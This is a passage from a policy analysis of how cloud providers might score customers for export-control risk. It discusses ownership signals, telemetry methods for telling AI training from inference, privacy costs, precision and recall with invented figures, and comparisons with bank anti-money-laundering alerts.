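The government chose that condition because it expects a link to harm, though people can dispute that link. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Supporters of the headquarters test can add that China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organizations to cooperate with state intelligence work. On this view, a private company with no state shareholders is still a concern, and the golden shares and investment funds hardly matter.

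Critics can answer that a legal duty to cooperate does not show that the state has any interest in a particular company's model. They can also point to the US government's own licensing, since Kenyon cites approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Officials evidently do not regard every Chinese parent company as a threat, though legislators who dislike those approvals would call them a mistake. The location of a parent company's headquarters seems best treated as a reason to review a customer, which is roughly how case-by-case licensing uses it.

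For dangerous models in general, the evidence is much weaker. Many of the most capable models come from US companies, and a careless or malicious developer can have its headquarters anywhere. (Scoring customers by country would also mean treating people differently because of their nationality, which needs a better justification than a weak correlation.)

There are still two good arguments for including ownership in the score. Officials can question, sue or arrest an identified owner, which is useful whatever the owner's nationality. Concealment is also grounds for suspicion, since a company that builds a costly chain of shell companies presumably has a reason, although that reason is often commercial. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes Chinese technology companies that set up corporate entities in Singapore and factories in Malaysia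 to weaken their association with China. Some may be avoiding export controls, while others may want to avoid tariffs or reassure nervous customers. Rich families also hide their holdings for tax or safety reasons.

A customer's state ties are a better guide than its nationality to what its model is for. A laboratory under contract to a military hacking unit is more likely than a retailer to build attack tools, and this is true of any country's military, including the provider's own. The provider therefore has to decide which governments' contracts worry it, a political judgment it would probably prefer to leave to officials.

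A provider looking for dangerous models would therefore do better to add points when it cannot identify a customer's owner than when the owner is in a particular country. It would have to ask domestic customers the same questions as foreign ones, which the 2024 proposal would not have required.

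## Whether chip type and workload patterns reveal what a customer is doing

A provider can monitor its own machines even when it cannot trace a customer's shareholders. The drug company on the scorecard avoided enhanced checks partly because its provider had not worked out what the company was doing with its 4,000 H100s. The provider doesn't need a foreign company register to find that out, but it has to infer the answer from outside the customer's software.

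### What a provider can measure

Providers normally promise not to look at customers' code or data, but they still know which machines they assigned, for how long, and roughly how hard those machines worked. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and found that the providers often already collected such technical data to understand workloads and optimize their services.

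| What the provider can record | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model, number of chips, network layout | Whether the customer could train a large model | The same cluster can serve users |
| Length of reservation, chip-hours | The most computation the customer could have done | Includes idle time |
| Power draw | Whether the work is steady, irregular or pulsing | Other regular jobs pulse too |
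| Traffic between servers | Whether many chips are working on one job | Simulations also exchange data |
| Traffic to the internet | Whether the customer is serving users | Work done in bulk offline produces little |
| Activity of chips and memory | Heavy arithmetic or heavy data movement | Hard to collect if the customer controls the machine |
| Length of the numbers in use | AI or most scientific computing | Unusual to collect for individual customers |

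Chip count and rental hours are better for ruling out kinds of work than for identifying them. Eight H100s rented for three months provide about 17,000 chip-hours. Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, even at an H100's peak speed, so that customer cannot have trained a model near the threshold on those chips. The drug company could have done so in a month, but the provider cannot tell from the bill whether it did.

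### What chip type adds to TPP

Once a provider has counted TPP, knowing which chip a customer uses adds fairly little information. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the standard H100. The extra memory is especially useful for running large models, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters. But developers also train models on H200s, so choosing them is only weak evidence of what a customer is doing.

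Some chips reveal more than others about what a customer is doing. Amazon designed its Inferentia chips to run trained models, so a customer who rents only those is probably not training a large one. Several gaming cards together can match an H100's TPP, but each has much less memory, and they lack the fast direct links that let data center chips work as a unit.

How the chips are connected is usually a better clue to the workload than which chip model the customer uses. A group of 759 H100s has the same TPP whether it forms one tightly connected cluster or is split among 95 separate servers around the world, but the cluster is suited to training a large model and the scattered servers to answering nearby users. Heim and colleagues suggest that the simplest way to classify a workload is to look only at the hardware the customer requested. In 2024, a customer who requested tens of thousands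 of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely to be doing large-scale training.

### Why training looks different

Training a large model repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The chips run the model on a batch of data (the forward pass), calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass), then exchange results and update the model. Each chip waits for the slowest before starting the next cycle, so thousands of chips work and pause together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second, with power falling by roughly 30 percent while the chips communicate.

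Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training a model uses about three times as much energy as running a finished one on the same amount of text. Running a model needs only a forward pass, while training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

Power use is less regular when chips serve users than when they train models. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips that switch rapidly between processing prompts, generating replies at lower power, and idling. People send requests at different times, so one server's peak often coincides with another's lull. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which operators could oversubscribe their power supply by about 21 percent when serving users, but only about 3 percent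 when training, because training peaks are synchronized.

Graphics work rarely needs constant traffic between servers. Scientific simulation can look more like AI training, because many servers may calculate a step, exchange results and begin the next. Numerical precision helps to distinguish simulation from training, since AI work mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while simulations usually need 32 or 64.

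If the drug company's chips were working with high-precision numbers, its provider could reasonably guess that it was simulating molecules. Low-precision numbers and a steady cycle of activity would suggest that it was training an AI model. But training a model to predict the shapes of proteins can produce much the same cycle as training one to find software vulnerabilities, so the provider would know the type of work but not its purpose.

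### Experiments on telling workloads apart

An early test used a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes 3,430 labeled jobs with records of processor use, memory use and temperature. Some jobs ran on several chips, which gave more than 17,000 chip records. The jobs fell into ten classes, each a particular neural network. Heim and colleagues report that machine-learning classifiers trained on this data reached 95 percent accuracy.

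That result shows that different networks leave different traces, but not that a provider can tell training from serving. Heim and colleagues also doubted that such results would apply to frontier AI in a commercial cloud. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, probably with more standardized software and data than real customers use, and on only a few hardware configurations. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a provider had to report customers to a regulator.

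Rahman and Tajdari studied the more useful question of whether a chip is training a model. Once a second, they read nine standard counters, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was a random forest, which combined the votes of 400 decision trees.

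The classifier correctly labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows as training or not. It caught 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly labeled 3.1 percent of the others as training. Of the windows it labeled as training, 97.4 percent were, though that figure would fall in a cloud where training was rarer than in the test. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from a run together, so the classifier was never tested on part of a run it had learned from. In a harder test on ordinary work, they held back one entire workload at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6 percent.

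These are the strongest results so far for a provider, because reading the counters adds little overhead and every recent Nvidia chip has them. The classifier was also more than 99 percent accurate on a data center chip that was not in its training data, as long as it had been trained on a variety of others. A version trained on a single gaming or laptop chip often scored below 50 percent on data center chips. The main doubt is whether the method works at larger scale. No run used more than eight chips, and the average run took about five minutes of chip time, whereas a cloud contract can cover thousands of chips for a year. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger jobs to be easier to recognize because larger jobs add traffic between chips, which is plausible but needs a test on a real cluster.

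In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured current from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A two-stage classifier, also built from random forests, first separated AI from other work and then training from inference. It was 97 percent accurate on models absent from its training data, whereas always guessing the most common class would have been 55 percent accurate. Training was distinguishable mainly by the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters, which is quieter than the rest of the cycle and never happens in inference.

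The inference in this experiment only processed prompts and generated no text. This made the comparison with training strict in one way, because both involved the same forward pass, but it left out most of what a chatbot does. A provider could install such probes, but would first want results from more than one chip.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulations to test whether a power meter for a whole facility could detect the training cycle. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, when the meter took at least two readings a second. Detection fell to 33 percent at one reading a second, which was too slow to follow the cycle.

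The simulated facility gave 90 percent of its AI power to one job, so the simulation suits an inspector checking a single developer's site. A commercial data center may have hundreds of customers behind one meter, so a provider would do better to measure each customer's racks. Bulk inference and other regular jobs can also trigger the detector, and batteries installed to protect the power grid can smooth out the cycle. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements but had not checked their simulation of inference against real traces.

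Providers have an advantage over these researchers because they can collect examples from the exact clusters they rent out. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider record known workloads on each large configuration, ask customers to declare what they are running, and check the declarations automatically with a classifier. Staff would investigate results with low confidence. Checking a declaration is easier than identifying an undeclared workload, and a mismatch gives the provider a specific question to ask.

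If the provider could reliably identify the hours spent serving shoppers, it could also leave them out of the retailer's compute total, which could keep ordinary business from pushing the retailer over a threshold meant for training.

### Mixed and changing work

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference because it involves both. The model attempts a task many times, which is inference, then software scores the attempts and a trainer adjusts the model to favor the better ones. In the asynchronous version, some chips keep generating attempts while others update the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the trainer in its system can end up waiting for finished attempts. A provider that classified each chip separately could conclude that the customer was mostly serving a model, although every chip was helping to train one. Regular transfers of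 updated parameters between the two groups of chips would be a useful clue that they were training a model together.

Kimpson and colleagues say their claims do not cover training without a synchronized cycle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two kinds of work may become harder to separate as their designs converge. The classifiers of 2026 may therefore need frequent retraining, and some of the distinctions they rely on may disappear.

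Customers also change what they do during a contract. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center in which user requests get priority and training jobs use the remaining capacity. A retailer that worked this way might run inference for shoppers during the day and train models overnight. A provider that checked only at noon would correctly identify the inference but miss the training. The provider would have to sample the workload throughout the contract and estimate how many chip-hours went to each kind of work, and someone would have to decide how much training makes a customer count as a trainer.

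### Bare machines and confidential computing

A provider that runs the host software can read the chip's counters without asking the customer. But many large customers prefer to rent bare machines and install everything themselves. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures assume that nobody has tampered with the counters.

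The provider still has its rental records, power meters and network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that network switches could supply some of the data for classification. A customer on a bare machine does not control those switches. Monfared and colleagues tested sending a chip timed puzzles and inferring from slow answers that it is busy. This works without trusted counters, but it uses power and reveals more about how busy the chip is than about what it is doing.

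Confidential computing further limits what the provider can see by isolating the customer's code and data in a protected part of the hardware that even the provider cannot read. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this. In principle, it could also help with customer checks, because a customer could prove one fact about a workload, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing the rest. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that these techniques still needed full validation in production. Until they are ready, a provider that offers confidential computing has to accept knowing less about the customer's work or ask for other evidence.

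A customer may also try to disguise training. Such attempts lowered detection rates in some of the 2026 experiments, though they usually made the training slower or less efficient.

### A recommender or a language model

Applying the US exclusion for commercial recommender systems requires telling recommenders apart from other models, which none of these classifiers does. A retailer has to train its recommender as well as run it, so even a perfect training detector would flag the retailer along with a language-model developer. If the Shenzhen retailer said that all its 1,000 H100s were used for product recommendations, its provider would need another way to check the claim.

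One possible signal is the share of a chip's peak speed that a model uses. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up stored information about users and products, so the chip's arithmetic units are often idle while data is fetched from memory. *Kunlun* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Meta, puts typical use at 3 to 15 percent of peak for advanced recommenders and 40 to 60 percent for language models. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports 1.43 percent for one recommender and says low figures are common for models that rely heavily on lookups.

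However, the gap is closing. Hou and colleagues redesigned a recommender for Meta's advertising and raised its figure from 17 to 37 percent on Nvidia's B200 chips. The language model in *Beam Model Technical Report* reached only 21 percent during its main training, on the similar B300. A provider that used a threshold of 25 percent would misclassify both.

Calculating these percentages requires the size of the model and the amount of data it processes, which the developer knows but the provider does not. The provider would have to estimate them from chip activity, but the standard utilization counter shows only whether a chip is busy, so a chip that mostly waits for memory can still appear fully used.

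Recommenders are also becoming language models. *MTServe* (2026) describes an industry shift toward systems that treat a shopper's history as a sequence and generate the next item, much as a chatbot generates the next word. *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) fine-tunes existing language models to recommend products, using rented Google Cloud machines with eight A100 chips each. Training the same network on shopping histories or on novels involves essentially the same arithmetic, so no power meter could tell them apart. Officials would also have to decide whether a language model that recommends products counts as a recommender.

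Evidence from outside the chip is more promising. A live recommender receives requests from the retailer's website, answers in a fraction of a second with a short list, and is busiest when people shop. A chatbot sends longer replies over several seconds. The provider could check whether the timing and volume of traffic fit the retailer's explanation without reading the contents. Training produces no such traffic, so the provider could ask for a description of the model and data, or have an independent auditor inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. It could also ask the retailer to keep recommendation work in a separate account. This evidence could give the provider a reasonable belief about what an honest retailer is doing, but that belief would rely much more on documents and inspection than on the provider's own usage measurements.

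### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers can object that monitoring exposes what they pay a provider to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and to reconstruct users' text. Heim and colleagues caution that some technical records could reveal details of a customer's data. If a provider kept millions of power readings a second, thieves would have reason to steal them, even if the provider itself had no intention of misusing them.

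Much of the detail that creates the privacy risk seems unnecessary for deciding whether a customer is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy using nine counters, read once a second, that do not include the model's parameters, training data or code. Gargiulo and Kulp found that cutting their sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second lowered accuracy only from 97 to 95 percent.

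Even coarse measurements can expose trade secrets, because the type of workload can itself be a secret. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own. Their product teams would be interested to know when a rival begins a large training run and how many chips it uses. The providers already know the number of chips from the bill, but they could use a classifier to learn when the training started and stopped. They could limit the harm by deleting the raw readings once they have labelled the workload, and by keeping the labels away from sales staff and model developers. Heim and colleagues want the terms of service to state what data a provider collects, how it stores them and what it may use them for.

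Customers also lose more privacy when the provider needs a more specific answer. A few coarse counters may show that the retailer is training something, but to establish that the model is a recommender, the provider may need to see documents, data or code. A rule that exempts a particular use therefore gives customers who want the exemption a reason to reveal more about their work than a tier based on compute alone would require.

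## How much precision the extra signals add

Collecting each extra signal takes staff time and reduces customers' privacy. Supporters of tests with several signals expect better precision. How much precision improves depends on how the signals differ between customers of concern and everyone else. An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

### Adding one signal to a compute threshold

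Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, and 20 of them are fronts that rent chips for companies barred from buying them. A compute threshold flags 200 customers, including 12 of the fronts. Its precision is 12/200, or 6 percent, and its recall is 12/20, or 60 percent.

The provider also checks whether each customer's parent is in D:5 or undisclosed, which is the ownership warning sign on the invented scorecard. This sign appears in 75 percent of the fronts (the rest have convincing false papers) and 10 percent of the harmless customers. Within each group, it is equally common among small and large customers. The 200 large customers therefore include 12 × 0.75 = 9 fronts and 188 × 0.10 = 18.8 harmless customers with the sign.

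| Test | Customers flagged | Fronts among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large compute and ownership sign | 28 | 9 | 32% | 45% |
| Large compute | 200 | 12 | 6% | 60% |
| Ownership sign | 1,013 | 15 | 1.5% | 75% |
| Either one | 1,185 | 18 | 1.5% | 90% |

Requiring both signals raises precision fivefold but misses three fronts that the compute threshold would have caught. The provider runs 172 fewer checks, or about 57 fewer for each front missed. Accepting either signal catches six more fronts than compute alone but requires 985 more checks, or about 164 for each additional front.

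Bank reporting gives a rough idea of how long those checks might take. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a survey in which banks took an average of 21.41 hours, ten times the official estimate, to complete a suspicious activity report, the form banks use to tell the government about a suspected customer. If an enhanced check took as long, the provider would need about 600 hours for the rule that requires both signals, 4,300 for the compute threshold and 25,400 for the either-signal test. The last figure is full-time work for about 14 people.

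The result also depends on the target. If the 20 customers were developers of dangerous models, the ownership signal might appear in 15 percent of them instead of 75 percent. Requiring both signals would then raise precision only from 6 to 9 percent, while recall would fall from 60 to 9 percent.

### What a score can do between the extremes

Two yes-or-no signals, large compute and the ownership sign, divide the customers into four groups. Fronts make up 32 percent of the customers with both signals, 1.7 percent of those with large compute only, 0.6 percent of those with the ownership sign only, and 0.02 percent of those with neither. A well-made score ranks the groups in that order, and the provider works down the list as far as its staffing allows.

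With staff for 200 checks, the provider would check the 28 customers with both signals and then the 172 with large compute only. The compute threshold flags the same 200 customers, so the ownership sign would change only the order of the checks. With staff for 100 checks, the provider would find about 10 fronts by following the score, compared with 6 by checking a random half of the large customers. The ownership sign is therefore most useful to a provider that cannot check all its large customers.

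Suppose the provider adds odd payment details as a third signal, and half the fronts have them, compared with 5 percent of harmless customers, regardless of size or ownership. If each signal earns one point and the provider flags everyone with at least two points, it flags about 90 customers, including 13 or 14 fronts. Precision is 15 percent and recall is 68 percent, both higher than with compute alone.

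With unequal weights, a provider can flag some pairs of signals and not others. The weakest pair is the ownership sign with odd payment details, since only about 6 percent of the small customers who have both are fronts. If compute carries more points than either of the other signals, the provider can set a cut-off that excludes this pair. It then flags 38 customers at a precision of 28 percent, and recall drops to about 53 percent. A regulator could write either test as a fixed rule but would have to amend the rule to switch tests, whereas a provider with a score only has to move the cut-off.

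### Likelihood ratios and double counting

Odds give the same results. Before the provider knows anything about a customer, the odds that it is a front are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. Each signal multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of customers of concern who have the signal divided by the share of other customers who have it. For large compute, the ratio is 60 percent divided by 1.88 percent (188 of 9,980), or about 31.9. For the ownership signal, it is 75 percent divided by 10 percent, or 7.5.

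odds = (1/499) × 31.9 × 7.5 ≈ 0.48

Odds of 0.48 to 1 are a probability of 0.48/1.48, or 32 percent, as in the table. A clean ownership record is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 25 percent divided by 90 percent, or 0.28, which lowers a large customer's chance of being a front from 6 percent to 1.7 percent. A score should therefore give some credit for it.

Precision depends as much on the starting odds as on the signals. If the provider had 2 fronts among its 10,000 customers instead of 20, the same rule with the same likelihood ratios would have a precision of less than 5 percent.

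Multiplying the odds gives the wrong answer when signals are not independent. Suppose the provider enters one ownership fact twice, as "parent's headquarters" and as "nationality of controlling company". The odds go up by another factor of 7.5, to about 3.6, and the estimated chance that the customer is a front rises to 78 percent. The true figure is still 32 percent, because the second entry adds no information and only 9 of the 28 flagged customers are fronts. The inflated estimate might lead a manager to close an account that they would otherwise have investigated.

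Double counting can also put customers in the wrong order. Large customers without the ownership sign are more likely to be fronts than small customers with it, but if the sign is counted twice, the small customers rank higher. The provider would then check the 985 small customers, which include 6 fronts, before the 172 large ones, which include 3.

Signals that partly duplicate each other, such as a shell company's recent incorporation and its undisclosed parent, are harder to spot. The provider could treat them as one factor or, if it has enough cases, measure how common the combination is in each group.

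### What banks' figures show

Banks have combined signals like these for decades, with low precision. In 2017, 19 US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. These figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group that considers the present rules outdated. The ratio is only a rough measure of precision, because several alerts can lead to one report and a report records a suspicion, not a proven crime.

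The trade magazine Retail Banker International gives a similar figure, an often-repeated estimate that 95 percent of alerts from traditional systems are false positives. Unit21, which sells monitoring software, defines the "false-positive rate" as false alerts divided by all alerts, which is one minus precision. Statisticians normally divide false alerts by the number of harmless cases instead. The invented compute threshold has a false-positive rate of 94 percent under Unit21's definition and 1.9 percent under the statisticians'.

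The survey's figures for customers are closer to what a cloud score would produce. The banks rated about 2.36 million customers high risk. They filed reports on a median of roughly 6 percent of them, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3 percent. Judging how much the ratings helped would also require the same percentages for customers rated low and medium risk.

Bank reports offer another comparison between a test of volume alone and one that requires suspicion. Law enforcement followed up on an average of 0.44 percent of banks' reports of large cash transactions and a median of 4 percent of their suspicious activity reports, a rate about nine times as high. But the banks filed 5.2 million cash reports, so each kind of report led to more than 20,000 follow-ups. The comparison somewhat favors suspicious activity reports, because a bank's stated suspicion gives investigators more reason to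 follow up.

Volume thresholds are easy to adjust. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, cites an official analysis estimating that doubling the dollar thresholds in 2018 would have cut banks' cash reports by 65 percent and their suspicious activity reports by 21 percent. These percentages measure the work saved, but the number of real cases lost is much harder to estimate.

Figures on recall are rarer. The ABA Banking Journal reports that over two years, more than 87 percent of the investigations that US tax authorities recommended for prosecution had a related bank filing. For the FBI, the share of investigations linked to either kind of report ranged from 16 to 40 percent in fiscal 2024, depending on the crime. These percentages leave out criminals who were never investigated. They also include cash reports, of which banks filed 20.5 million that year, so some suspects had a filing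 only because they handled a lot of cash.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to a "90 percent" effectiveness figure from the Treasury's financial-crime bureau because it is only the share of surveyed officials who said they valued the data. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of banks, sees no reliable evidence that its members' monitoring has produced a proportionate increase in highly useful information.

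Automation could make low precision easier to tolerate by cutting the cost of each check. But the Thomson Reuters Institute's *More SARs, not better ones* warns that AI agents are about to increase banks' filings dramatically, though more filings do not mean better intelligence. A cloud provider could have the same problem if it used automated checks to send the government a thousand weak suspicions a year.

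### Simple sums, fitted weights and expert judgment

Once a provider has chosen its signals, it can add them up with equal weights, fit weights to past cases, or ask an experienced investigator for an overall opinion. Psychologists have compared these methods since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence and found that fitted formulas predicted outcomes better than clinicians did. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that even crude formulas could outpredict clinicians. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested the idea on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies.

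The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and what happened, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

| Prediction | Experts or other judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (Dawes) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Dawes) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students (Dawes) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
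| Managers, company A (Yu and Kuncel) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Managers, company B, first sample (Yu and Kuncel) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Managers, company B, second sample (Yu and Kuncel) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. The fitted weights look best for the managers, but Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same people, which overstates their accuracy. Dawes reports results on new cases, where equal weights beat fitted weights in both student examples. He says fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they reliably do better. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 predictors, or 78 patients per predictor, while the Illinois study had only 9 students per predictor.

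By this standard, a provider with 20 confirmed fronts has enough cases to fit a weight for about one signal, even if it has 10,000 customers, because nearly all the information about what fronts look like comes from those 20. Equal weights are therefore a sensible way to start. The provider still has to know whether each signal raises or lowers the risk, put the signals on a common scale and remove duplicates. Equal weights also work best when each signal raises the risk regardless of the others.

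Experts are still needed to choose the signals. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did. An investigator may likewise be good at noticing a fake-looking company website but poor at deciding how much it should count against five years of paid bills.

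Yu and Kuncel traced much of the experts' inaccuracy to inconsistency. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew a set of random positive weights and applied it to every candidate. These formulas beat the experts in 77 percent of the runs at company A and in every run for both samples at company B. When the weights changed from candidate to candidate, the average correlation dropped by about half. Experts should do better than formulas when a rare fact overrides everything else, but Yu and Kuncel caution that people tend to think such facts apply more often than they do. This is a reason for a cloud provider to write down the overrides in advance and keep them few.

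Later research is less one-sided. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that earlier reviews of structured risk judgments had not compared tools directly with unstructured judgment, and that 89 percent of the underlying studies had serious flaws. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* made the direct comparison across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments about future offending, and found that the tools' total scores again predicted better.

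Structured judgment, in which an expert works through a fixed list of factors but makes the final decision, may do better still. Zhu, Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, combined 28 studies and found structured judgment more accurate than formulas. For tools that predict violence, Palo Alto University reports no significant difference between structured judgment and formulas. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas were rarely superior to doctors' judgment and usually traded missed cases against false alarms.

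The case for writing down the signals and treating them consistently is therefore much stronger than the case for letting a formula decide. Neither approach guarantees high precision. According to Palo Alto University, only 41 percent of the people whom violence tools rated high risk went on to commit violent offenses, although such offenses are common in the groups these tools assess. The National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* summarizes a review in which 24 percent of the 24,827 people went on to offend. Raising precision from 24 to 41 percent multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The same improvement would raise a cloud provider's precision from 0.2 percent to only about 0.4 percent.

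### Why a cloud score is hard to validate

Investigators would confirm few cases, so any estimate of precision would be rough. If the rule that requires both signals flagged 28 customers and investigators confirmed 9 as fronts, the rule's long-run precision could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 51 percent. That would still be enough to show that the rule was more precise than a compute threshold that flagged 200 customers, of whom 12 (6 percent) were fronts. Recall is much harder to measure, because the provider would have to know how many fronts it missed.

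After a year with this rule, the provider's own records would show 9 fronts and list the other 11 as ordinary customers, so recall would seem to be 100 percent. Training a model on those records would not help find the other 11. The software company DataRobot describes a money-laundering model that learns from whether a reviewed alert led to a suspicious activity report. Such a model can reduce pointless alerts, but it learns nothing about launderers who never triggered one.

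Checks on customers can also make a score look more accurate than it is. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain diners to tip badly, neglects them and gets a small tip. Similarly, a provider that investigates Chinese-owned customers more thoroughly will confirm more violations among them, even if violations are equally common among other customers.

Sometimes a check produces no answer. The new Singapore company may leave rather than name its parent. Reporting it to the government may not settle the matter, since the American Bankers Association complains that a bank that files a report typically "hears nothing more". Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* adds that reviewers judge these reports largely by qualities visible at filing, such as clear writing, rather than by whether they helped an investigation.

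Customers also adapt. If more fronts gave a false Canadian parent, so that only 30 percent of them showed the ownership sign instead of 75 percent, the rule that requires both signals would find between 3 and 4 fronts on average, with a precision of 16 percent and a recall of 18 percent. The provider would see fewer confirmed fronts than the year before and might conclude that its checks had deterred them.

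### What would measure the gain

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no estimate of precision or recall when it announced the November 2026 rule. It also did not say how much computing capacity China had obtained through remote access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026 (range 680,000 to 1.46 million). That capacity could be spread across five very large customers or more than a thousand just above the 12,000,000 TPP line, so the estimate cannot be used to work out the starting odds. Cloud providers may have better figures, but it is unclear whether any has published them.

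A useful data set would list every customer's signals as the provider knew them before any check, including customers it never flagged. It would also need outcomes determined by people who had not seen the score, such as court findings or a government's confirmation of who used the chips. Several providers could pool such records with customers' names removed, though they would still have to avoid counting the same front company twice.

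A provider could estimate how many fronts it misses by checking some unflagged customers at random. A plain random sample would be wasteful, since 500 checks among the 9,972 customers the two-signal rule leaves out would find one front about every two years. The provider could do better by sampling heavily from customers with one signal and lightly from the rest, then correcting for the different sampling rates. If it checked one in five customers in a group and found one front, it would count that front as five.

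A provider could measure the gain from extra signals in a trial with a fixed number of checks. It would draw up two lists of 200 customers, one by compute and one by score, and give investigators the combined list without saying which list each customer came from. Only customers on a single list would affect the comparison. With the three invented signals, the lists would share 148 names. The 52 customers on the score list alone would include an average of 3 fronts a year, and the 52 on the compute list alone would include an average of 0.5. One provider could easily get a misleading result in a single year, but ten providers of this size would together expect about 30 fronts found only by score and 5 found only by compute.

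## Provider discretion and inconsistent results

A trial across ten providers works only if all ten use the same score. If each could choose, they would probably write their own, as banks do. The 2024 IaaS proposal also gave providers discretion. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, explains that providers would have developed their own procedures for verifying identity. Two careful providers could then have followed the same rule and treated the same customer differently.

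### Six scorecards for the same four customers

On the invented scorecard, the drug company with the unclassified workload scored 3 points, the Singapore company 9, the Beijing subsidiary 5 and the Shenzhen retailer 4. Enhanced due diligence began at 5 points. Each row below the first changes only one choice.

| Provider's choice | Drug company | Singapore company | Beijing subsidiary | Shenzhen retailer |
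|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scorecard | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Factors: leaves out workload, which it cannot see on bare machines | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weights: 5 points for large compute instead of 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut-off: 6 points instead of 5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Override: always checks customers with a D:5 parent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing answers: 2 points for an unclassified workload | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

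All six scorecards are defensible, and no two of them select the same customers. Only the Singapore company gets enhanced checks from every provider.

Providers have to use judgment about missing answers even where official guidance covers them. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes the 2025 red flags for chip sellers, which treat an incomplete answer about a customer's headquarters like a refusal to answer. But providers can still disagree about how long to wait for a reply, or whether "several investment funds" is a complete answer to a question about owners.

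Employees also use discretion when assigning points. They must decide whether a two-year-old company with a sparse website has a track record, or whether a burst of activity counts as training. Two employees of the same provider could therefore give the same customer different scores.

Fixed rules reduce inconsistency but do not eliminate it. According to Crowell & Moring, the May 2026 guidance on companies with a D:5 or Macau parent responded to confusion in the industry. The confusion followed the government's announcement a year earlier that it would not enforce the newer AI Diffusion Rule, though the older requirement had applied throughout.

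### Large accounts and severe penalties

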